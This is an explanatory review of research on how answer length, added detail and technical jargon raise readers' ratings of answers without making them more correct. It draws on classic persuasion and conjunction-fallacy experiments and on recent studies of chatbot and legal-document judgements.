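# How length, detail and technical vocabulary raise the judged quality of answers

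## How a cue can raise a rating without improving the answer

People often have to judge answers they cannot check, as when a patient reads about a drug, a house buyer reads a surveyor's report, or someone asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject. Psychologists have run many experiments on what influences these judgements, and computer scientists now run similar ones with chatbot users. In many of these experiments, readers rate an answer higher when it is longer, more detailed or more technical, even when it is no more correct. In others, the effect disappears or reverses. The result depends largely on what readers were rating and what they could compare the answer with.

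The question of why bread goes stale can be answered briefly: "The starch in it slowly hardens, even if no water escapes." It can also be answered at length: "Bread goes stale because of something that happens to the starch inside the loaf. As the hours and days go by, this starch slowly hardens. One might suppose that the loaf has to lose water for this to happen, but it does not: the starch hardens even in a loaf from which no water escapes." The second answer has five times as many words but makes the same two claims. A food chemist would see that at once, but a reader who knows nothing about starch can't check either claim. That reader can see only that the second answer is longer, seems to have taken more effort, and addresses an objection. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study in which people said which of two chatbot answers they trusted more, one participant described this difficulty: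 "Without any previous knowledge, there isn't much that I can really say here."

A *cue* is a noticeable feature of an answer that a reader uses to judge its quality without checking its content. Length, amount of detail and specialist words can all be cues. *Judged quality* means any rating that a reader gives an answer. *Inflation* is a rise in judged quality without a matching rise in correctness or explanatory worth. If a reader gives the short bread answer a 4 and the long one a 6, the two extra points are inflation, unless the slower pace helped the reader understand. *Discrimination* is how well a reader's ratings separate good answers from bad ones, so measuring it requires a set of ratings.

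Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, call a rating inflated when a reader's satisfaction exceeds the reader's own understanding. They add that such a rating may still be rational, since a reader can take an unfamiliar term as a sign that somebody else understands the matter. A cue's effect on ratings therefore doesn't show whether the cue is reasonable evidence of quality.

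### Four ratings that can move apart

Researchers mostly collect four kinds of ratings: how satisfying an answer is, how convincing it is, how confident the reader is that it is correct, and which of two answers the reader prefers. These ratings measure different things, though it is easy to treat them as one.

Satisfaction questions are usually worded as if the thing being explained is true. Cruz and Lombrozo asked "How satisfying did you find this explanation" on a scale from 1 to 7, about answers to questions such as why scented candles cause bladder cancer. A reader can rate the explanation 6 and still doubt that candles cause cancer, so in a later experiment Cruz and Lombrozo asked separately how true the explanation seemed. Their confidence question measured whether readers felt they knew enough to decide if the claim was correct. Another study might use "confidence" to mean belief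 that the answer is right, and the two results would not be comparable.

Convincingness is how far an answer shifts a reader towards accepting its conclusion. A barrister's speech may be very convincing and still leave a juror thinking the conclusion unlikely. A preference between two answers doesn't show how good either one is. If a hundred readers each find the longer answer a tenth of a point better, it gets every vote, even though the average ratings barely differ. A reader can also prefer one answer while believing neither.

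The same edit can look like an improvement or a loss depending on which question readers answer. When Cruz and Lombrozo swapped technical terms into circular explanations (explanations that only restate what they are meant to explain), satisfaction rose by 0.40 points on the seven-point scale. Comprehensibility, the readers' rating of how understandable the text was, fell by 0.48.

The gap between scoring and choosing also appears among experts. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged legal documents that a language model had written to three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers chose between two documents, they picked the one of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents one by one against a checklist, the one intended to be better scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half.

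An explanation can raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants attempted a hard task, then saw an AI system's answer, then saw an explanation of it. The answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation raised their confidence further, while accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no such increase in confidence. On a seven-point scale, people's confidence in their decisions averaged 5.78 with no explanation, and 5.78 and 5.70 with two kinds of explanation. So even for one kind of rating, a result from one task may not hold for another.

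### Crossing good and bad answers with the cue

A study that finds only that people prefer long answers doesn't show that length inflates ratings, because the long answers may be better. To separate the two, researchers usually write good and bad versions of each answer, each with and without the cue. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, with material from the 2008 experiments on irrelevant neuroscience.

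One of their items concerns the "curse of knowledge", the habit of overestimating how many other people know a fact that one knows oneself. The good explanation is that people have trouble setting aside their own point of view, so they project their knowledge onto others. The bad explanation, that people judge other people's knowledge less well than their own, only restates the finding. The cue is an opening remark about brain scans that links the habit to circuitry in the frontal lobe. It is placed before either explanation and gives no reason for the habit.

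Comparing the ratings of good and bad explanations without the remark shows how well readers tell them apart. Repeating the comparison with the remark shows whether they can still do so equally well. Comparing the ratings of one explanation with and without the remark measures the cue's effect, and researchers can do this separately for good and bad explanations. If the remark raises the ratings of bad explanations more, statisticians call this an interaction between the cue and quality.

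All of this assumes that the added material is irrelevant. Researchers ask experts to confirm it, but Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) acknowledge in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* that the extra information may have improved the explanations in some way the experts missed. If it did, some of the apparent inflation in ratings is a fair response to a better text.

The number of versions each reader sees also matters. In Väth and colleagues' classroom experiment, each of 887 students rated a single explanation. In their online study, most of the 430 participants rated four explanations, one for each combination of quality and cue, each about a different phenomenon.

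A reader who sees only one explanation has nothing to compare it with, which is how most people meet an answer in ordinary life. But the ratings are noisier, because some students mark generously and others harshly. Väth and colleagues report that a clear pattern emerged only after about 400 students had given a rating. When each reader rates several versions, these differences between markers cancel out, but a reader who has just seen a plain answer is more likely to notice the technical one, and perhaps to guess what the experimenters are testing.

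To address this worry, Cruz and Lombrozo ran one experiment in which each reader saw explanations either all with jargon or all without it. They also dropped their question about how much jargon the text contained, in case it made readers notice the manipulation. Jargon still raised readers' satisfaction with circular explanations.

The topic also adds noise to ratings. In the online study by Väth and colleagues, average ratings differed among the 18 phenomena about as much as they did between good and bad explanations. In an experiment with only one or two topics, a difference caused by the topic can therefore look like an effect of the cue. Väth and colleagues suggest that their results may differ slightly from the original ones partly because of whether each reader gave one rating or several.

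### An invented example

In this example, a reader rates ten plain answers, five right and five wrong, from 1 to 7 for how likely they are to be right. Somebody then adds a cue to all ten, say by padding them to five times their length, and the reader rates them again. The table shows two possible results, using invented numbers.

| | Ratings of the right answers | Ratings of the wrong answers | Gap between the averages | Answers rated 5 or more |
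|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 1 | 4 right, 1 wrong |
| Cue lifts every rating by a point | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 1 | 5 right, 4 wrong |
| Cue lifts only the wrong answers | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 0 | 4 right, 4 wrong |

When the cue raises every rating by one point, the ratings still separate right answers from wrong ones as well as they did before. If each right answer is paired with each wrong one and a tie counts as half, the right answer comes out ahead in 84% of the pairs, with or without the cue. When the cue raises only the ratings of the wrong answers, the two sets of ratings become identical and the figure drops to 50%, the same as chance. But the average over all ten answers rises by a full point in the first case and only half a point in the second, so a study that reported only the average rise would wrongly suggest that the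 cue does more harm in the first case.

A cue that raises every rating equally also does harm. If the reader acts on any answer rated 5 or more, the cue raises the share of wrong answers among those acted on from one in five to four in nine. The ratings also keep separating right answers from wrong ones only while every answer carries the cue. A padded wrong answer and a plain right one both average 5, so a reader choosing between them does no better than chance. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015) reports a similar result from 255 people who compared good and bad explanations directly. They generally picked the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience.

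Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people with a high-school education AI answers to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and few participants could have solved the problems themselves. When participants saw only the answer, they accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. When they also saw an explanation arguing for the answer, they accepted 74.0% of the right ones and 58.0% of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade without informing.

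In the study, acceptance rose for right and wrong answers alike, but it rose more for the right ones, so the gap between the two grew from about 6 points to 16. The rise for wrong answers was roughly four judgements in a hundred, which could easily be chance with 25 people in each group. The study does show clearly that people's sense of being helped is only loosely related to their accuracy. Participants found the one-sided explanation helpful 83.0% of the time and the AI's raw working only 56.5% of the time, yet they judged correctness slightly better with the raw working (60.4% against 58.3%).

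An explanation is more than a cue because it may contain something the reader can use, so extra text sometimes deserves a higher rating. In *Trust Me on This*, people picked the more reliable of two chatbot answers as the more trustworthy in 84 of 300 cases without explanations and in 165 of 300 with them.

### Why length, detail and vocabulary are hard to separate

It is hard to add detail to an answer without adding words, and technical terms often add new claims. In the candle example, the plain circular explanation was that burning candles changes how bladder cells replicate. The version with added jargon specified a change in "base excision repair", one way cells repair their DNA. That version is longer and more technical, and it contains a new claim that may be true or false. If readers rate it higher, the length, the vocabulary or the new claim could be the reason.

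To separate the effect of technical vocabulary from that of length, Cruz and Lombrozo wrote two technical versions of the plain text. One added technical terms, which lengthened the text from 10–15 words to 20–22. The other replaced plain words with technical terms and kept the length the same. Satisfaction with circular explanations rose by 0.68 points when they added the terms and by 0.40 when they substituted them, so technical vocabulary has an effect that extra length cannot explain. The remaining 0.28 points may come from the additional words or from the plain wording that the second version lost.

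The effect of length is easiest to isolate when an answer can be made longer or shorter without changing whether it is correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore uses school arithmetic problems, which can be solved correctly in a line or a page. It tests whether reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score answers, prefer long wrong answers to concise correct ones. The results may not hold for people, but the same test would work with human readers.

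Length and quality are harder to separate outside arithmetic. In the legal documents that Yang and colleagues used, higher intended quality was closely correlated with greater length. To separate the two, they regenerated the weaker document in each pair to reverse which document was longer, and had returning lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better document was associated with its length. The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Yang and colleagues decline to call the whole 66% a bias, since careful legal work has to cover edge cases, which takes more words.

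## Answer length on its own

The early studies that people still cite as evidence of a preference for length only partly succeeded in varying length without changing content. Most of them also measured what people did or believed, not how they rated a text.

### An empty reason at the copying machine

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, asked 120 people about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York to let an experimenter go first. Some heard only the request, and others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". A third group heard "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, since everyone at a copying machine has to make copies. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

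When the favour was small, 9 of 15 people agreed to the bare request, 14 of 15 to the request with the empty reason, and 15 of 16 to the one with the real reason. When the favour was large, the empty reason made no difference, with 6 of 25 people agreeing whether or not they heard it, while 10 of 24 agreed when given the real reason. Langer and colleagues concluded that when little is at stake, people follow a script of agreeing to a favour that comes with a reason, and respond to the form of the sentence while ignoring its meaning.

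This experiment is weak evidence that people prefer longer explanations, though Weisberg and colleagues cite it for that claim in their 2018 paper. Nobody rated the reasons, and a person can step aside for a stranger while thinking the stranger's reason silly. The empty reason added both six words and the form of a reason, so the experiment can't show which of the two made people step aside. Only five more people stepped aside when given the empty reason than when given no reason.

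The copying-machine result also may not be reliable. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) describes two later copying-machine studies, with 42 and 96 people, that did not reproduce it. In an earlier study in the same paper, people were evidently paying attention to what the reason meant, because they agreed less often when a stranger said "because I don't want to wait" than when the stranger claimed to feel really sick.

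### The theory of judging by surface features

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) presents a broader theory of persuasion, which also centres on the idea that people attend to content only when they have cause to. "Elaboration" means careful thought about the arguments. Suppose a finance minister proposes a tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults a tax lawyer and works out next year's tax bill under the new rules. Another supports the plan because the minister seems trustworthy. Petty and Cacioppo call the first kind of persuasion the central route and the second the peripheral route.

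The route a person takes depends on motivation and ability. Motivation rises when the subject affects the reader personally. Ability depends on factors such as background knowledge, distraction and how clear the text is. As either falls, the reader relies relatively more on simple cues. Petty and Cacioppo list the number of arguments as one such cue. Even a highly motivated reader may have to fall back on cues if they lack the ability, which is roughly the position of a patient reading about an unfamiliar drug.

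The theory doesn't imply that more text always raises agreement. Petty and Cacioppo say a feature of a message can work as an argument, as a cue, or by changing how hard the reader thinks. Nine arguments look more impressive than three, but they also give a careful reader more to evaluate. Petty and Cacioppo compared these numbers in an experiment published in 1984. One of their demonstrations was about whether students should have to pass a comprehensive examination. A strong argument for it was that a national accrediting board would then give the university its highest rating. A weak one likened exempting undergraduates from the examination to racial discrimination.

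*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* summarises earlier research as showing that more arguments produced more agreement among readers who had little at stake. It reports that among readers who cared about the issue, the effect depended on how good the arguments were. The paper's own experiment did not fully match this pattern. The researchers made some students care by letting them vote on their own final examination questions, then gave students either three or nine arguments of moderate quality. Neither the number of arguments nor the students' involvement had a significant overall effect.

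Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found that readers who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two. These readers had reason to think about each argument, and four more decent arguments are four more reasons to agree. So a study that varies the number of arguments does not isolate the effect of length, at least for careful readers.

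Petty and Cacioppo define a strong message as one that leads people who think about it to have mostly favourable thoughts. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out that this definition is empirical, based on how readers react rather than on whether the argument is sound. If careful readers didn't respond to argument strength, the researchers could conclude that the arguments weren't really strong and keep the theory. So when careful readers favour strong arguments, this doesn't show that they can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

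### The same arguments in more words

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, came much closer to isolating length. They first gave students two minutes to list their beliefs about preserving the environment and two minutes to list things they had done about it. They used the total number of items to measure how much each student could draw on. Of the 120 students, 39 listed fewer than four items and 40 listed more than six.

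A week or two later, each student read an interview with a biology graduate student who gave three arguments against preservation. The evidence came from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal* in the strong version and from sources such as a friend's father on the board of a car company in the weak version. Each argument also had a long form of about 160 words and a short form of 83 words if strong and 71 if weak. The long form had more detail but made essentially the same points, and pretest readers rated the two forms as similarly strong and easy to understand.

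The table gives the students' opinions after reading, on a 15-point scale. Higher numbers mean the student had moved further towards the speaker's position. The average before reading was 2.18.

| Items the student had listed | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| More than 6 | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

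Students with little relevant knowledge ended up about a point and a half closer to the speaker's position after the long version than after the short one. For students with a lot of relevant knowledge, the difference was about a tenth of a point, but strong arguments moved them over a point further than weak ones. The theory predicts this pattern. Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn a rule, "length implies strength", because the strong arguments they have met tended to be longer.

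The statistics give weak support to the pattern in the table. Length had a significant effect only among the students who knew least, but the test of whether the groups differed from each other was not significant. Each combination had just 8 to 14 students. Students who listed more items also tended to care more about the subject, so the experiment doesn't fully separate knowledge from motivation.

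Extra length made the students who knew least more willing to agree, but it had no detectable effect on how students rated the arguments. Wood and colleagues asked how strong, convincing, fair and carefully thought out the arguments were, and combined the answers into one rating. Even the students who knew least gave the strong arguments about 10.5 out of 15 and the weak ones about 6.4, yet the strong arguments did not persuade them any more than the weak ones. Length did raise ratings of the speaker's expertise across all the groups, though the effect was only just significant.

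### Longer explanations

Kikas's 2003 study of university students' ideas about physical phenomena is the usual citation for the effect of length on explanations, as opposed to arguments. It found that students judged longer explanations to be closer to those an expert would give. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* describes this as a preference for longer explanations, even where the extra length adds nothing to their quality. But students may expect experts to give longer explanations without finding those explanations more satisfying.

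In *Teachers' conceptions and misconceptions concerning three natural phenomena* (2004), 198 trainee and working teachers judged how adequate explanations were compared with current science. They saw simple descriptions, descriptions with scientific terms, explanations containing a misconception, and correct scientific explanations. These differ in content as well as length, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of length.

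The 2008 experiments on irrelevant neuroscience made length a pressing question because adding the neuroscience made every explanation longer. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Critiquing a Classic*, objected that an untrained or bored reader might simply have judged the longer text to be better. The longer texts were also more complex, because they seemed to offer two explanations, one psychological and one about the brain. Neuroskeptic suggested adding a third kind of text, with extra psychology in place of the neuroscience.

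Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of explanations while irrelevant social psychology did not, and Rhodes and colleagues found that neuroscience still raised ratings when the texts were equally long. But both teams matched the lengths by adding material to the plain explanations. If readers found that material irrelevant, it may have lowered their ratings of the plain explanations and made neuroscience look better by comparison.

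### Padding and cutting the same explanations

The first experiment in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* separated the effect of length from that of neuroscience by varying the two independently. For four of the original 18 phenomena, the researchers padded the plain explanations with superfluous wording, using only psychological ideas, until they were as long as the original neuroscience versions. They also cut the neuroscience versions until they were as short as the original plain ones. Each phenomenon had a good and a bad explanation of each kind and length, eight in total.

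Each participant saw explanations that were all long or all short, and all with neuroscience or all without it. Each phenomenon was randomly paired with a good or a bad explanation. The description of the phenomenon stayed on the screen alone for ten seconds. The explanation then appeared below it, and participants rated how satisfying the explanation was from –3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying).

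Long explanations had an average rating of 0.34 and short ones 0.12, a gap of 0.22 points. This was less than a third of the 0.71-point gap between good explanations (0.58) and bad ones (–0.13). Individual ratings had a standard deviation of almost 1.8 points, so the length effect was about an eighth of a standard deviation, and its confidence interval came close to including zero. Neuroscience had a separate effect of almost the same size, with explanations averaging 0.34 with it and 0.11 without it.

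The best-fitting statistical model had no interaction between length and quality. As far as this experiment can show, padding raised the ratings of good and bad explanations alike, as in the middle row of the invented example above.

The effect also varied across the four phenomena. The regression coefficients in the table are about half the size of the raw gaps in points.

| Phenomenon | Effect of length | Effect of quality |
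|---|---|---|
| Babies' ability to do simple arithmetic | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| The attentional blink | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Sex differences in spatial reasoning | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Seeing an object and imagining it | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Only the last of the length effects is significant by the usual standard. Length mattered most for the phenomena where readers were worst at telling good explanations from bad ones, as you would expect if readers rely on length when they can't judge the content. But this pattern rests on only four numbers, and the differences in the length effect may be chance, since the best-fitting model didn't need a separate length effect for each phenomenon.

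In a footnote, the researchers report that the whole length effect came from women, who gave long explanations an average of 0.38 and short ones –0.03. Men gave long ones 0.27 and short ones 0.33. The researchers had not expected this difference and say they cannot explain it. They left gender out of the main analysis because it did not affect the other results. Their two later experiments did not compare long and short texts, so they could not test whether the difference would recur. Until somebody repeats the comparison, it is as reasonable to suspect a fluke as a real difference between men and women. A fluke of this size would also make the average length effect less certain.

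Even the number of participants is unclear. The abstract gives 322 for the first experiment, but the method section lists 204 undergraduates and 177 online workers, and both this list and the eight subgroups add up to 381. The abstract's totals for the other two experiments are also lower than those in the method section: 255 against 260, and 159 against 170. In the third experiment, the difference of 11 happens to equal the number of people who, by chance, saw only good or only bad explanations. In the first experiment there were 47 such people, too few to account for the difference of 59. The paper reports that these people stayed in the analysis and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

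### When extra text lowers a rating

In the experiments that kept the content the same, longer versions did a little better or no differently. Longer versions did clearly worse when the extra text contained something readers could recognise as bad. When researchers separately varied the numbers of strong and weak arguments for the exam proposal, adding weak arguments to strong ones made the message less persuasive. The theory predicts this for readers who care about the issue, because they consider each argument and count the poor ones against the rest. At the copying machine, adding "because I don't want to wait" to the request likewise gave listeners a reason to refuse.

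Padding that only repeats or elaborates a point, like the extra words in the answer about stale bread, gives no such target to a reader who doesn't know the subject.

Marks for student essays are hard to interpret for a similar reason, since students who write more may also have more to say. A fair test would give markers a padded and a trimmed version of the same essay, with the same claims and mistakes in each.

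## Detail and the number of claims

Unlike padding, detail adds specific claims to an answer. Each can be true or false, so a fact-checker has more to check.

An answer can gain three kinds of detail. The answer about stale bread might describe a step in the mechanism, by adding that the starch hardens because its molecules pack together into crystals. It might name another cause, such as water moving from the crumb into the crust. Or it might mention something irrelevant to the question, such as the loaf having cooled on a wire rack. Irrelevant science in an explanation is an example of the third kind.

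### Five claims at 90% each

Adding a claim can never make an answer more likely to be entirely true. Under the conjunction rule, the probability that two claims are both true is never higher than the probability of either claim alone, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A). For example, if 30 loaves out of 100 are stale, at most 30 can be both stale and home-made. The rule applies whether or not the claims are related.

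If an answer makes five independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten such claims, it is about 35%. Claims in a real answer usually depend on each other. If the five claims are always either all true or all false, because one misunderstanding would make them all false, the probability that all are true is 90%. If no two of them are ever false at once, it is 50%.

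The five-claim answer still contains 4.5 true claims on average, compared with 0.9 for an answer that makes only one of those claims. A reader who wants to learn as much as possible may reasonably prefer the longer answer, but should be less confident that all of it is right.

### Added detail that made a story seem more probable

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often break the conjunction rule when the added claim fits what they already know. In their best-known problem, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply as a student about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because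 every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how probable a description is by how well it matches the picture in their minds. Linda doesn't sound like a bank teller, but she does sound like a feminist, so mentioning feminism improves the match. When the researchers left out the personality sketch and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule.

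A causal link between two claims can have the same effect. In another problem, 58% of 115 students thought a randomly chosen man, Mr F., was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the second claim was instead that an unrelated man, Mr G., was over 55, the figure fell to 29%. Both versions added one claim, but the added claim helped to explain the heart attack only in the first.

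Adding a motive can also make an act seem more likely. Students were told about Mr P., an importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked possible findings of a police investigation into him by likelihood. Half of them read that he had killed one of his employees, and 23% of this group ranked that above his being a drug addict. The others read that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50% ranked that above drug addiction. The motive excludes killings out of revenge or in self-defence, so adding it can only lower the probability. In other problems of this type, Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tended to raise the estimate if it explained the act reasonably well, seemed fairly likely in itself, and would not have come to mind unprompted.

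People also gave higher probabilities to forecasts that included more detail. In April 1982, some students estimated the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983, and others the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. That July, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, did a similar task. One group estimated the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%. Another estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a break at 0.47%.

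People who knew the subject made the error too. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 practising doctors short case descriptions and asked them to rank symptoms by probability. One case was a woman with a blood clot in her lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. In direct comparisons across five such cases, an average of 91% of the rankings rated an unusual symptom combined with a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

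### Whether readers were answering a different question

The main objection to these experiments is that readers understand the options differently from the experimenter. Someone who sees "Linda is a bank teller" beside the longer option may take it to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist. On that reading, choosing the longer option does not violate the rules of probability.

Tversky and Kahneman anticipated this reply and tested it. They asked a new group to rate the probability of each statement from 1 to 9, which gave nobody a reason to read the shorter one as excluding feminism. The longer statement averaged 5.6 and the shorter one 3.5. In another version, the shorter statement said Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, and 57% still rated the longer one higher. Of the 62 doctors they asked, 60 said they had taken each symptom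 to be one of several the patient might have.

The forecasts are even harder to explain in this way. According to the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, nobody could have taken the break in relations to mean a break without an invasion, because each group saw only one statement. But this also means that no single forecaster gave two contradictory estimates. Some of the students who saw only the flood may never have thought of a Californian earthquake, while the longer statement gave the others a way a flood could happen. The result shows that detail raised people's estimates, but not that they would have kept those estimates after seeing both statements.

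Another version of the reply is that "probable" can mean plausible or believable in ordinary speech. When Tversky and Kahneman instead asked people which statement about Linda they would bet on to win $10, the error rate fell from 85% to 56%, so the wording probably accounts for part of the original figure. It can't account for all of the errors, because people made the same mistake when betting on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. They could win $25 if their chosen sequence came up somewhere in 20 rolls. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so the longer sequence could never appear without the shorter one. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer one, presumably because it had a more typical share of greens.

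Asking about numbers of people helped much more. In one problem, students estimated how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many both were over 55 and had had one. The table gives the share of students who gave a higher number for the second group than for the first.

| | Estimates in percentages | Estimates out of 100 men |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks, and heart attacks in men over 55 | 65% | 25% |
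| The same, after also estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% | 11% |

In 1996, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made such results central to a dispute with Kahneman and Tversky, arguing that many supposed biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies (Collins, *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*). Tversky and Kahneman think that counting individual men makes it obvious that one group is part of the other. The rival explanation, that "how many" has fewer meanings than "probable", can't explain the drop from 65% to 25%, because the percentage question didn't use "probable" either.

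Students might still have misread the percentage question as asking how common heart attacks were *among* men over 55. Tversky and Kahneman asked another group exactly that, and the average answer was 59%. The students who had made the error gave an average of 45%, so they were not simply answering that question instead.

Tversky and Kahneman built their problems to produce this error, and they say the results give no unbiased estimate of how often people make it in ordinary life.

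Tversky and Kahneman also describe a question to which the longer statement about Linda would be a good answer: "What do you think Linda is up to these days?" A good answer has to balance being right against being informative. A forecast of inflation between 6% and 9% is more informative than one of 3% to 12%, but less likely to come true. They define the expected value of a statement as its value if true multiplied by the probability that it is true. With invented numbers, a narrow forecast with a value of 3 and a probability of 60% has an expected value of 1.8, while a wide one with a value of 1 and a probability of 95% has an expected value of 0.95. They doubt that this explains their own results, because people also made the error in bets and numerical estimates. But in most studies of explanations, people rate how good or satisfying an explanation is, and rating a detailed one higher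 doesn't break any rule of probability.

### Trivial detail before mock jurors

A detail that adds nothing to the story can also affect listeners, because they may treat it as evidence about the source. Bell and Loftus (1988), in *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, had people act as jurors in a written civil case about a car that hit a pedestrian. The driver and the pedestrian gave conflicting accounts. The relative detail of each side's testimony influenced which witnesses the jurors believed and how they divided the blame.

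In experiments published the next year, the two researchers used trivial details. In one, which Bell describes in *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, college students read about a criminal trial with two eyewitnesses. The prosecution's witness identified the defendant as the culprit, and the defence's witness said it was somebody else. In one version, the defence's witness said the culprit had dropped "a few store items", and in the other, "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". The prosecution's witness always said "a few store items", but for some students she also admitted, when asked, that she couldn't remember what they were.

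Among students who read this admission, 47% voted guilty when the defence's witness had been vague, compared with 6% when that witness had named the sweets and the drink. When nobody asked the prosecution's witness about the items, the detail had no statistically significant effect. Bell interprets this to mean that students took memory for the dropped items as a sign of memory for the culprit's face. Students did rate the defence's witness as having the better memory for the face when the testimony was detailed.

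That inference may be mistaken. Bell cites a 1981 experiment by Wells and Leippe in which people who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details *less* accurately than others did. The effect of detail also seems to depend on the setting. In four later studies by Bell and Jones, minor details had no significant effect on how honest a person seemed. The 41-point gap in the trial appeared only when one witness's memory visibly failed and the other's did not, and a reader with a single answer can't make that comparison.

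### Explanations with more causes

The details of what was dropped in the shop don't explain the crime, but a further cause may make an explanation better as well as longer. The Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations* discusses work by Zemla, Sloman, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado on what people value in everyday explanations. They took 24 explanations from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers, with three for each of eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy. Each of 235 people rated one explanation on its quality and many other attributes.

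Zemla and colleagues also drew a diagram of the causes in each explanation and counted the root causes, meaning those that the explanation doesn't trace back to anything earlier. Explanations with more root causes got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.64, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and so did longer explanations (0.60). The number of root causes and the length each predicted ratings even after the researchers allowed for the other.

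The number of steps between a root cause and the outcome barely correlated with the ratings (0.08). So in this sample, people gave credit for additional causes but not for longer chains of mechanism. They gave lower ratings to explanations in which they noticed gaps, so a missing step can hurt an explanation even if extra steps don't help it. There were only 24 explanations, by different writers, so many other differences between them could explain these correlations. For instance, length no longer predicted ratings once the researchers controlled for how well written each explanation seemed.

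Their second experiment varied the causes directly. For each of six questions, they prepared two explanations that named different causes and a third that combined them. One question was why China's population was still growing under its one-child policy. One explanation said the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural people, and the other said people were living longer and wealthy couples could afford the fines. Each of 90 people saw one version for each question.

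The joined version scored higher than the average of its two parts on all six questions. It scored significantly higher than the stronger part on three and was never worse. Overall, 75 of the 90 people gave joined versions a higher average rating. But joining two explanations also doubles the number of words, and padding alone raises ratings slightly, so some of this preference may be for longer text rather than for more causes.

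Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cause is 90% likely to be real and, if real, brings about the outcome half the time. Adding a second, independent cause with the same probabilities lowers the chance that the whole explanation is true from 90% to 81%. But if both causes are real, the outcome follows 75% of the time instead of 50%. Readers should therefore be less confident that the longer explanation is true, but should still prefer it if they are judging how fully it accounts for the outcome.

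They suspect that many readers ask only the second question and assume that the causes are real. One of their explanations attributed China's growth partly to a falling death rate, but the rate had risen slightly since the policy began.

### When people prefer fewer causes

Other experiments have found a strong preference for fewer causes. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose Treda, an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms, and two other diseases always cause one symptom each. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. Of these, 39% justified the choice by saying that one disease was more likely than two, and 39% by saying that one was enough. Only 17% appealed to simplicity itself.

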